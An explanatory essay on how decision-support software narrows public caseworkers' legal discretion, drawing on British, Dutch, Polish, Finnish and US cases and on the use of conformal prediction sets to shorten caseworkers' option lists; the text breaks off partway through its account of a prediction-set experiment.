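# How Algorithmic Decision Support Changes Caseworkers' Legal Discretion

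## Caseworkers' discretion and the tools that advise them

Caseworkers are public officials who decide individual people's cases or prepare those decisions. They award or refuse benefits, assess how much care an older person needs, grant visas and refer unemployed people to jobs or training. The law fixes the outcome in many of these cases, but in others it leaves the caseworker some discretion, which is the power to choose between outcomes that the law permits.

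Public agencies have used computers in casework for about sixty years. At first they stored records and printed letters. Later they began to score applicants, rank options, recommend decisions and summarise files. Software that does this for an official who still formally makes the decision is called decision support. It may use a short list of if-then rules or a model trained on thousands of past cases, and either kind can leave the caseworker with fewer options in practice than the law allows.

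### Rules, standards and choices

Some of a caseworker's questions have a fixed answer once the facts are known. In the Dutch child benefit scheme, which Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe in *Automated Discretion*, the amount changes when the child turns 6 or 12. Other provisions set a standard, with words like "reasonable" or "valid reason", and the caseworker must judge whether the facts meet it. Two careful officials can disagree about that, and a court may later rule that one of them was wrong. Even after an official has established the facts and found that the claimant had no good excuse, she may still have to choose between several lawful outcomes.

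Finnish social assistance, the last-resort payment for people whose other income does not cover their living costs, combines rules, judgement and choice in one procedure. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) describes how officials may cut the payment of someone who refuses work or an activation measure. The age limits (17 to 64) and the two-month maximum are rules. Officials judge whether the person had a valid reason and whether a cut would endanger the minimum living standard for a dignified life. They also choose the size of the cut. Until February 2026 the ceiling was 20 per cent for a first refusal and 40 per cent for repeated refusals, and the law was intended to let officials make smaller cuts after looking at the individual case.

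Scholars often use "discretion" more loosely. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) compares legal and other views of the concept and finds that it has many facets. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) counts the judging of standards as discretion too. The wider usage is reasonable, since an official who accepts an excuse has in effect decided to do nothing. But the distinction between judging a standard and making a choice matters when software is involved. A programmer can code a clear rule with little loss, but coding a standard requires picking one reading of it, and coding a choice means making it in advance for everybody.

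In a hypothetical case, a claimant on unemployment benefit misses an appointment, and the law lets the caseworker take no action, warn the claimant, cut the payment by a quarter, cut it by half, or suspend it. The sensible choice depends on whether the claimant has missed appointments before, why they missed this one, and whether they could pay the rent on half the benefit. Taking no action is also an exercise of discretion. *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Busch, 2019) follows the legal scholar K. C. Davis in defining discretion to include "the possibility of no sanction at all".

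### The case for discretion and the case against it

The standard account of how officials use this freedom comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial say over what they get, such as welfare workers, police officers, teachers and judges. They never have the time or staff to examine every case in full, so they rely on routines. Lipsky wrote that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). If every caseworker in an office responds to a first missed appointment with a warning, that is the office's policy in practice, even if the minister has announced a different one.

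Legislatures accept this discretion partly because they cannot foresee every situation, and a rule written for the ordinary case can produce an absurd result in an unusual one. Public policies also have conflicting aims. A benefit system exists to keep people housed and fed, and also to get them into work, and a sanction may serve the second aim at the expense of the first. A fixed tariff resolves that conflict the same way for everyone, whereas discretion lets a caseworker consider the particular person. Green notes that many people believe the state owes them that consideration.

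Officials tend to agree that discretion is necessary. The Norwegian judges and tax caseworkers whom Busch interviewed said they need it because information is uncertain, consequences are severe and legislation is complex. Their testimony deserves somewhat less weight, though, because when Busch surveyed 125 street-level officials, professional identity explained their belief in the importance of discretion better than the complexity of their decisions did.

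The same freedom is also an argument against discretion. Dutch officials once awarded student grants almost entirely on their own view of the applicant, and Bovens and Zouridis give examples. Girls could get less than boys because they were able to sew their own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. These anecdotes don't establish how common such reasoning was, but they show that an "individual assessment" can rest on prejudice or a chance observation. Two applicants in the same position could receive different amounts without knowing why.

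Officials must treat everyone alike by following rules, but they must also respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Lipsky called this an "essential paradox." The same tension exists in law, where principles of equality and proportionality limit discretion, but in many systems an official who applies a fixed rule without considering the individual case commits a legal fault known as fettering.

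### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that Lipsky's account no longer fitted the large agencies that process thousands of similar cases. They described two other types of bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer, fills in fixed templates and has little discretion left, because the software assesses the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains or objects. The remaining staff design systems, manage production, work on the help desk or deal with objections.

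The Dutch student grants office went through all of these stages. In the mid-1960s it began to use computers to store data and print decisions. Printing decisions required templates, which required categories, which in turn required a standard way of assessing cases, so each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for it, but in practice they pressed a button to accept. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 then set out the assessment in detail. After that, clerks typed in the forms, and a person judged a case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the clerks began to disappear too.

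Dutch officials lost their discretion over speeding fines in a single step in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a driver off with a reprimand, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a fixed fine followed, whatever the circumstances. The law contributed to this change as well as the software. In the same year, the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and the new law ruled out the reduction for a missing sign. Prosecutors therefore lost the legal power to grant that reduction, whereas officials in the grants office of the early 1980s stopped using options that were still lawful because the screen no longer offered them.

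On this account, discretion moves from caseworkers to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define vague terms and which exceptions to build in. They can get this wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expenses rules built into the student finance system. Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in the change, since details such as whether an applicant arrives by car do not affect an automated decision. They also feared a new kind of arbitrariness, in which a relevant fact is left out of the decision because the system has no place for it.

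In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson in which legal quality rose when an expert system fully supported the decision. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily, an early example of what researchers call automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis tentatively concluded that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three types. This conclusion rests on a small literature, but it is troubling because tools that advise a human official belong to the screen-level type.

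Later writers sometimes forget the claim's limits. It concerns large agencies working under law with an if-then structure, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Within those limits it has held up well. Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, and that they settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. The software also determines which cases reach officials, mostly those that a built-in rule flags as a fraud risk or that have a foreign element the databases do not cover.

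### Does technology curtail discretion or support it?

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named the two sides of the dispute over how technology affects frontline discretion. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or abolishes this discretion, while the enablement thesis is that it gives officials and citizens more resources to act with.

Zouridis and colleagues, who proposed the system-level bureaucracy, discuss some of the evidence against curtailment. In one Dutch study, inspectors kept their leeway by behaving strategically towards the system. Another study, by Jorna and Wagenaar, found that room for interpretation survives at the operational level and that computers only hide it. Officials can often influence a decision through the information they enter, even when they cannot change the output. This hidden discretion hardly supports enablement,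 because the record looks uniform and a supervisor or court is less likely to notice the judgement behind it.

Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that computerised routines can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones, which depend on expertise and contact with the client. The literature has since grown, and Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, covers 168 articles. *ICT and discretion*, a review of work published between January 2017 and October 2022, found that artificial intelligence was by far the most commonly studied technology, which it had not been in 2018. Researchers still do not agree on how much technology influences discretion, and Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, starts from the position that the extent of the influence is unclear.

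Part of the disagreement disappears if one separates the information a tool provides from the options it offers. Suppose a caseworker's screen shows at a glance that the claimant kept the last eleven appointments, but the menu below it offers fewer responses than the law allows. The enablement thesis is right about the information, which supports a better choice than a paper file in a cabinet would, and the curtailment thesis is right about the menu. A study that tests only whether "technology" affects "discretion" will average the two effects.

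### What the tools produce

Decision-support tools can be sorted by what they show the official. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools used in children's services. A British local authority's dashboard flagged children who met preset criteria, using data such as school attendance and free school meals. A US county's model gave each case a risk score, which intake teams brought to their weekly meetings on whom to investigate. Another British tool produced a two-page brief with a risk summary, a chronology and guidance on suitable interventions. The grants computer of the early 1980s produced a recommended decision. Other tools produce a ranked list of people or possible responses.

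For the missed appointment, the five kinds of output might look like this:

| Output | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rule classification | "Unexcused absence", because the file contains no medical certificate |
| Risk score | 7 out of 10 for missing the next appointment |
| Ranked list | The possible responses in order, with suspension at the top |
| Recommended decision | "Cut by half", with a button to accept |
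| Drafted or summarised file | A one-page history of the claim and a draft letter announcing the cut |

These types of tool overlap. Sorting cases by score produces a ranked list, and adding a cut-off produces a classification. A summary can work as a recommendation because of what it leaves out, which matters more now that generative AI (software that composes text on request) can write the summary and the letter together. The sophistication of a tool's method does not determine how much discretion the caseworker keeps. A risk score from an elaborate model may leave all five responses open, while a simple drop-down menu may rule out three of them.

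Busch classifies agencies by how far the computer goes towards acting on its output. In an "infocracy", the tools inform officials and may suggest alternatives. In a "canocracy", the computer decides and carries out the decision unless an official overrules it. In a "robocracy", no person takes part.

Suppose a claimant misses an appointment, and the caseworker opens the case in a tool that displays only two responses, cutting the payment by half or suspending it. The law still allows the caseworker to take no action, warn the claimant or cut the payment by a quarter, but the tool doesn't display these milder responses. The caseworker makes the choice, and the file will record a decision by a human official.

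Finland offers a close real parallel. Kela, the national social insurance institution, took over basic social assistance from the municipalities in 2017 and runs it through a central benefit system and detailed guidelines. The law allows cuts below the ceiling of 20 or 40 per cent, but Tuomola and Saikkonen report that in practice the cuts have been flat-rate. They studied bills and guidelines and did not observe officials at work, so they cannot tell how much the software, the written instructions and the caseload each contributed. In its 2017 instructions, Kela mentioned that a cut could be smaller if the full percentage would be unreasonable. In the August 2023 version, it urged officials more strongly than before to use their discretion, but dropped the passages about smaller cuts.

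## Where a tool removes options

Before a caseworker opens a file, software may have selected the case, labeled it and attached a recommendation. It may also control which reasons the caseworker can enter and which outcomes appear at the end. Any of these steps can cause option-narrowing, in which the caseworker loses options that the law still allows. Sometimes an option disappears from the screen. More often it stays, but choosing it takes longer, requires a written reason or means contradicting a warning.

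Agencies in Britain, Poland and the United States have built tools that narrow options at six points in a case. An official still made the formal decision at each point, and most of the agencies' defences rely on that fact.

### Selecting and labelling cases

A visitor who needs a visa for the United Kingdom must satisfy an official that the visit is genuine. The official must believe that the applicant will leave when the visit ends, will not live in the country through repeated visits and can pay for the trip without working. These are judgements about credibility. Before the pandemic, officials received about 2.5 million applications a year, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), a report by the independent inspector of Britain's border and immigration system.

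In 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced an automated Streaming Tool to help with this volume. The tool used data on visa risk, including nationality, to rate each application red, amber or green, and showed the rating to the official. A red rating did not remove the option of granting the visa, but the official now had to grant it against a warning, and if the visitor overstayed, the file would show that she had ignored it.

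In a report published in 2017, inspectors had already raised the concern that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". They also found that the Home Office's quality checks did not account for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. An official may read an unexplained bank deposit as a sign of deception in a file marked red, but pass over the same deposit in a file marked green.

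In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it amounted to unlawful race discrimination and that it contained feedback loops. To illustrate a feedback loop, suppose officials would refuse 10 per cent of applicants from each of two countries if they examined all files equally closely. The tool marks one country red, and closer examination raises refusals there to 15 per cent. If those refusals then count as evidence of risk, the following year's data will make that country look riskier than the other, although its applicants have not changed.

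The Home Office had some legal basis for treating nationalities differently. A ministerial authorisation then in force allowed officials to examine certain groups more closely, even where this would otherwise be direct discrimination. No judge ruled on whether the authorisation was enough, because the Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 as part of its response to the case.

Under the replacement, staff checked four criteria by hand: whether the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland or lived in certain European countries, whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income, whether the applicant or sponsor had been in work for two years, and whether the stay would be shorter than a month. An application that met at least three criteria counted as "non-complex" and went to a junior official. All others counted as "complex" and went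 to an official one grade higher. The label described how difficult the case was and who should handle it, so it suggested a decision less strongly than the colour red did.

In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that officials could examine more rigorously, along with a framework for extra checks such as interviews and document verification. The next month it began using a database for part of the sorting. When Neal's inspectors visited two decision-making centres in the winter of 2022–23, they found that officials were, overall, deciding applications on their individual merits and considering the evidence soundly. This counts against the view that any label settles the case, but it doesn't show how officials had treated red files under the old tool. The inspectors also found that complex applications took longer and that some staff relied on unofficial notes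 which nobody had checked, so a label could delay a decision even where it did not affect the outcome.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that is used even earlier, when officials choose which cases to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that helps select claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people. Officials then review the selected claims in the normal way. The DWP will not disclose some of the model's criteria because, it says, doing so would weaken the protection of the benefit system.

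In its defence, the department stresses that staff will always make the decisions on the selected cases. This is a good answer to the fear that a model will stop somebody's payments, but a weaker one for claimants under review, because selection is already a decision with consequences for them. Nor does it address errors in the claims that the model passes over, since reviewers are not asked to open those files.

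Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, which would mean that about 79 of every 100 people reviewed were already getting the right amount. This could be an argument for the model as well as against it, because better selection would spare some of them a review. But the Lab also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A model could find more errors per review and still subject those groups to most of the unnecessary reviews, so the department would need to publish both how many errors the reviews find and how the unnecessary reviews are spread across groups. The £1.7 billion that the department says the reviews have saved measures the effect of the programme, not of the model. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, has said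 that it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

### A category that fixes the menu

From 2014, Polish law required job centres to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and the profile determined what help a person could get.

Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The official asked the unemployed person a set of questions in a computer-based interview. The software combined the answers with registration data such as age, sex, education and time out of work to calculate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to return to it. People in the first profile, whom the system treated as almost ready for work, mainly got job offers and some advice. People in the second could get the widest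 range of help, including training and work placements. The third profile was for people with the most serious difficulties. They were largely excluded from the standard courses and placements and depended on special programmes, which not every office ran.

Suppose an official interviews a man of 55 who has been out of work for three years, and thinks a forklift course would get him a job in a nearby warehouse. If the software puts him in the third profile, she has to change his profile before she can send him on the course. She must therefore dispute the classification of the whole person to get him one item of help. The law allowed officials to do this, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the profiles were almost always right or officials lacked the time or confidence to question them.

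The labour ministry defended profiling as a way to fit help to individual needs and to spend a limited budget where it would do most good. This defence has some merit, since a job centre cannot send everybody on a course. But the profile also ruled out forms of help in advance, including in offices that had places to spare.

The legislature attached each menu of help to a profile, much as Dutch law fixed the amount of a speeding fine, and the software determined which menu applied. The scoring rules were therefore very important, and the government had set out the data they used in a ministerial regulation. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the scope of the data had to be set by statute. The judgment concerned who may write such rules and left open whether the profiles were accurate or fair. Parliament could have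 moved the rules into a statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019 instead.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

An agency can leave every option on the screen and still make some take more work than others. The Home Office's tool for immigration enforcement, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), is an example. It applies "business rules", lists of conditions that a case must or must not meet, to a large pool of records, and does not learn from data. Officials then see a list of cases in order of priority, with a recommendation about which action to consider next, which they can accept or reject.

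Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, spent a year making freedom of information requests about IPIC before the Home Office disclosed redacted user guides. The organisation's *Automating the hostile environment* highlights two features of the tool's design. Officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The tool also allows more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

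Writing a reason for a rejection is a small burden in one case, but it adds up over many. Suppose an official deals with 60 recommendations a day and each reason takes two minutes to write. If she rejects 15, she spends half an hour writing reasons, while a colleague who accepts all 60 spends none and will also look more productive. The difference in time limits also favors acceptance, because an official who has second thoughts has longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than to do the reverse.

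The first feature, asking for reasons only when staff disagree, could have an innocent explanation, because an agency needs to know why staff disagree with its rules in order to improve them. But the agency would learn just as much about its errors if it also asked for reasons in a sample of cases where staff agree, and officials would then have less to gain by agreeing.

The Home Office gave its account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system, so accepting also takes some work.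 Once a year the Home Office checks a random sample of the data and rules.

These points are relevant but don't fully answer the objection. An office with no target for acceptances may still have a backlog, which gives caseworkers a reason to choose whichever answer is quicker. The Home Office could largely settle the matter by asking caseworkers to give reasons for acceptances too during a trial period, and publishing how IPIC's override rate changed.

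The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only indicates which case an official should take up next and never recommends whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, removals and the scheme for EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit. Both accounts may be literally true, because a tool can suggest that an official look at somebody's bail conditions without suggesting what those conditions should be.

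The order of the list matters a good deal in any case, and the best evidence is the Home Office's own argument for keeping the criteria secret. The department told the regulator that people who knew the criteria could make their cases "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If a low position on the list lets people escape enforcement, the rules that set the order come close to deciding who faces it.

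The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepted the Home Office's description of the tool after reading the unredacted documents, and allowed the department to withhold the rest. The ruling is of limited use to either side in the argument over human review, because the ICO was deciding whether publication would harm immigration control and had no reason to test how closely officials read the recommendations they accept.

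Privacy International put that question to the same regulator on 18 August 2025, in a complaint of about 100 pages. The complaint also covers a related tool, which the Home Office uses in its quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes this second tool as narrowing the choice further than IPIC does. The reviewer can only accept or reject a recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag on or to move the person to a tracking device not fitted to the body. An automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time the person must wear the ankle tag. The organisation also believes that the tool automatically treats periods when a tag is out of contact as breaches of bail. If so, the reviewer would be unable to tell a flat battery from an attempt to disappear.

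Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the legal claims, including one that human review is so weak that some decisions may legally count as solely automated. The organisation has asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using both tools. Its summary listed no outcome at the end of May 2026. Much of the complaint rests on redacted documents, and many of its findings are worded cautiously, such as that officials "appear" to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The evidence that accepting and rejecting a recommendation take different amounts of effort comes from the Home Office's own guides, and is much stronger than the evidence about how officials behave.

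### Which reasons the official can use

A caseworker also has to explain her decision, and software can limit the explanations she can give. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. Examiners who make the initial decision on a claim must use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the tool affects the substance of these decisions as well as their format.

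The regulations require the examiner to answer five questions: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches or is equivalent to one on an official list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant could still do a previous job, and whether they could do any other work. eCAT takes the examiner through these questions on a series of screens with required fields. From her answers it generates a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of its reasons. The regulations set the five steps and their order, but eCAT determines which options the examiner sees at each step and how she sets out her reasoning.

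At the fifth step the examiner consults a set of tables, the medical-vocational rules, which combine what the claimant can physically do with their age, education and work experience. When a claimant's circumstances match a rule exactly, that rule determines whether they are found disabled. When they do not, for example because the main problem is psychiatric, the examiner may use the nearest rule only as a framework for her own judgement. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work and generally leads to a finding that they are not disabled.

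In version 9.0 of eCAT, the SSA removed examiners' ability to use Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. It announced the change in an internal notice, Administrative Message 14056, and did not amend the regulation. According to Talbert, the change was meant to stop adjudicators from using the rule this way "inadvertently".

That word implies the agency's defence, which is reasonable. Someone who can do heavy work will usually have failed at an earlier step, because their impairment is not severe or because they could return to their old job. An examiner who reaches the fifth step and lets Rule 204.00 decide the claim has therefore quite possibly made a mistake, one that would lead to a refusal. The block may well have protected some claimants, and it also seems to have left examiners free to use the rule as a framework.

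Talbert objects to how the agency made the change. The block has no exceptions, even for the rare claimant whom the rule fits exactly, and the examiner cannot lift it. A judge who later reads the explanation will find no mention of Rule 204.00 and cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option of using it. Talbert argues that a change this binding may need the public notice and consultation that American law requires for new rules. He accepts that not every layout change would need this. He would limit it to tools that officials must use in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, that close off lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and that produce the record on which courts rely.

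Talbert gives no figures for how many claims the block affected or in which direction, so the example is rather weak evidence about outcomes. An administrative law judge who hears an appeal also considers the claim afresh, which protects claimants who get that far. Claimants who accept the first decision are therefore the most exposed to a mistake in eCAT. Still, the case shows that a single software setting can block a line of reasoning, even when the tool leaves both final outcomes available.

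### Deleting an outcome

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed release from the options its Risk Classification Assessment could recommend. The tool uses information about a person ICE has arrested, such as their criminal record and family ties, to recommend what to do with them while their immigration case goes on. Talbert reports that the change affected thousands of people and that one study estimated it had cut releases by half.

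The law still allowed release in many of these cases, and officers evidently continued to release some people, since releases did not fall to zero. ICE could therefore say, as the Home Office does of IPIC, that the tool only makes recommendations. If the estimate is right, though, those recommendations had a large effect on what officers did. The software's effect is hard to separate from that of the instructions and mood that came with it, because an agency that stops recommending release has probably become stricter in other ways too.

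The change also alters what counts as an override. Before it, an officer who released someone with strong family ties and no criminal record might have been agreeing with the tool. Afterwards, the same decision was always an override. Suppose the tool once recommended release for 10 people out of every 100 and officers followed it every time, and that it now recommends detention for all 100 and officers release 5. The override rate has risen from zero to 5 per cent. Someone who looked only at that rate would think officers had become more independent, even though they were releasing half as many people.

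ICE deleted a recommendation, which is less drastic than deleting the official's power to disagree, as Australia did with its aged care assessments.

### What a summary leaves out

A generated summary can narrow an official's options even when the menu of choices stays the same, because it changes what the official knows about the case. The Home Office has tried such summaries in asylum casework, where officials must decide whether someone would face persecution in their home country. There are often few documents, and much depends on whether the applicant's account in a long interview is believable. One tool uses generative AI to summarise the interview transcript. Another searches the department's country guidance and summarises what it finds.

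The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the pilot's interview summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and the guidance search saved 37. Staff found that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed these from the pilot. The department defends the tools by saying that they do not make decisions. The official remains responsible for the outcome and can go back to the full transcript.

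A caseworker can check a summary against the transcript, but the summary saves time only if she doesn't do so very often. She can check a false statement in a minute if the summary refers to the question it came from, but an omission has no reference, so she will find it only by reading the transcript that the summary was supposed to spare her.

Suppose an asylum applicant says in her interview that soldiers came to her house in March, but an earlier form gives the date as May. She explains that they came twice and that the form had room for only one date. A summary that reports the March visit but omits her explanation contains nothing false, yet it leaves the official with an unexplained contradiction in a claim that depends on the applicant being believed. The official is still free to grant asylum, but has not read the explanation that might have led to that decision, because it appears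 only on page 31 of the interview transcript.

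## When a shorter list of options improves decisions

An official who doesn't finish reading a transcript may decide badly because she knows too little, but officials who have read everything also make poor choices. A tool that removes some of their options can prevent some of these mistakes. Whether it prevents more mistakes than it causes depends on how often it removes the right option and how well officials choose among the rest.

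### The case for limiting the choice

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) argue in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* that caseworkers in job centres get little chance to learn from their own decisions. A caseworker who sends a man on a computer course rarely hears how he fares after he finds work or moves to another office, and she has seen too few people in his position to know what would have happened without the course. A national database can cover everyone who took the course and show whether they were in work a year later. The paper cites two earlier Swiss studies in which caseworkers did not seem to choose programmes any better than a random draw would have.

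Caseworkers also have different goals. When researchers asked Swiss caseworkers for their main goal with low-qualified clients, about 40 per cent named improving the client's personal situation, 35 per cent a lasting return to work and 25 per cent a quick one. Swiss law put far more weight on a quick return than on a lasting one, and none on the client's personal situation. Two clients with the same work history could therefore get different help from different caseworkers. If both caseworkers had to choose from the same short list, the difference in help would shrink.

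Consistency is a strong argument for narrowing the options, and even stronger for choices that rest on a chance observation, like the Dutch official's view of the student who arrived by car. A binding system may also save time, because clients have less to negotiate about. But consistency is worth much less if the list is poor, because an office can treat everyone equally badly. Behncke and colleagues also point out that caseworkers know things about a client's motivation and personality that a database records badly, and that caseworkers may lose interest in the job if they see themselves as "subordinates of a computer".

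In 1994 US states began to limit caseworkers' choice of which newly unemployed people to refer to re-employment services. States rank claimants by how likely they are to use up their benefits, then refer them automatically, starting with the most likely, until the places run out. A randomized evaluation in Kentucky found that the scheme shortened benefit claims by 2.2 weeks. Another evaluation put the reduction at half a week at most. Both figures cover the whole scheme, including the services, so neither shows how much claimants gained from being selected by a formula instead of by a caseworker.

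### How a prediction set works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that an agency could use to decide which options to drop from a list. It turns a model's scores into a short list, called a prediction set, with a known chance of containing the right answer. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from such a set so that they would not have to judge when to trust the model.

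Suppose a job centre offers five training courses, and assume for now that exactly one of them is right for each client. A model estimates the probability that each course is the right one. The agency then builds the list in four steps:

1. It gives each course a score, which is 1 minus the model's probability. A low score means a good match.
2. It takes n past cases in which it knows the right course, and which it did not use to train the model. It works out the score of the right course in each.
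3. It decides what share of misses it will tolerate, which statisticians write as α. It then sets the cut-off at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and an α of 5 per cent, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. For each new client, it shows only the courses that score at or below the cut-off.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.85, the result for one client might look like this:

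| Course | Model's probability | Score | Shown to the caseworker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Care work | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Office software | 0.16 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Catering | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Bookkeeping | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The list has at least a 1−α probability, here 95 per cent, of containing the right course. If the new client resembles the 99 past ones, the score of her right course is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, which would put the course on the list. This holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives many right courses a high score, which raises the cut-off and lengthens the list, possibly to all five courses.

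The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones. If the town's largest warehouse closes, the right course changes for many clients, and a cut-off based on last year's cases no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee is also only an average across all clients. If 900 of 1,000 clients are native speakers, a list that contains the right course for 97 per cent of them and 77 per cent of the others still reaches 95 per cent overall.

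### A test for whether the list helps

A caseworker who may choose only from the list will get a case right if the list contains the right course and she picks it. The list therefore improves decisions on average if:

coverage × success within the list > success without the list

Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right course of action. Success within the list is the share of those cases in which the caseworker picks it.

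Suppose caseworkers who see all five courses choose the right one for 70 per cent of clients. The agency gives them a shorter list that includes the right course for 95 per cent of clients, and when it is included, they choose it 85 per cent of the time. They now get 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75 per cent of cases right, so the list helps. The agency then tightens the cut-off, which leaves most clients with one or two courses. Choosing becomes easier, and caseworkers pick the right course 92 per cent of the time when it is listed, but it is listed for only 75 per cent of clients. They now get 0.75 × 0.92 = 69 per cent of cases right, slightly fewer than without the tool.

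Coverage also limits accuracy, so even a perfect caseworker choosing from a list with 75 per cent coverage cannot get more than 75 per cent of cases right. The better caseworkers already are, the less a list can help them. An expert who is right 96 per cent of the time on her own will do worse with a list that has 95 per cent coverage. An agency that makes the whole office use one list may therefore improve the decisions of its newest staff but worsen those of its best.

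### The people a good list harms

A list that helps on average can still leave some people worse off. Among 400 clients, for example, caseworkers might choose the right course for 280 without the list and 323 with the 95 per cent list. The list leaves out the right course for 20 clients. If the caseworker would have chosen correctly on her own for 8 of them, the list has caused what Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, at a rate of 8 in 400, or 2 per cent. The list therefore helped 51 clients and harmed 8, for a net gain of 43.

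This calculation assumes that a caseworker who would pick the right course from all five would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. That is plausible but cannot be checked, because the same person cannot decide the same case for the first time both with all five options and with a shorter list. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that people do at least as well on average with a shorter list that contains the right answer, but it gives only a range for the harm. In the example, that range is 2 to 29 per cent. The upper limit adds all 108 clients for whom the caseworker alone would have been wrong and the list contained the right course. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

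If an agency accepts the stronger assumption, it can estimate the harm before using the list, by comparing the list with decisions that staff made without it. It can also set a ceiling on that harm. With 999 past cases and a ceiling of 1 per cent, it may use only cut-offs that would have excluded a caseworker's correct choice in 9 or fewer of them.

When the researchers tested this on data from an image-recognition task, they found some harm at every cut-off that restricted people's choice. The cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy caused harm above a 1 per cent ceiling. An agency that wants the best average result may therefore have to accept more harm to individuals than it would like, and should decide openly how much to accept.

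### Forbidding other choices or allowing them

The test assumes that the caseworker cannot choose anything outside the list. Letting her do so might help in some cases where the list omits the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 online participants, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bottle or boat. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any other category.

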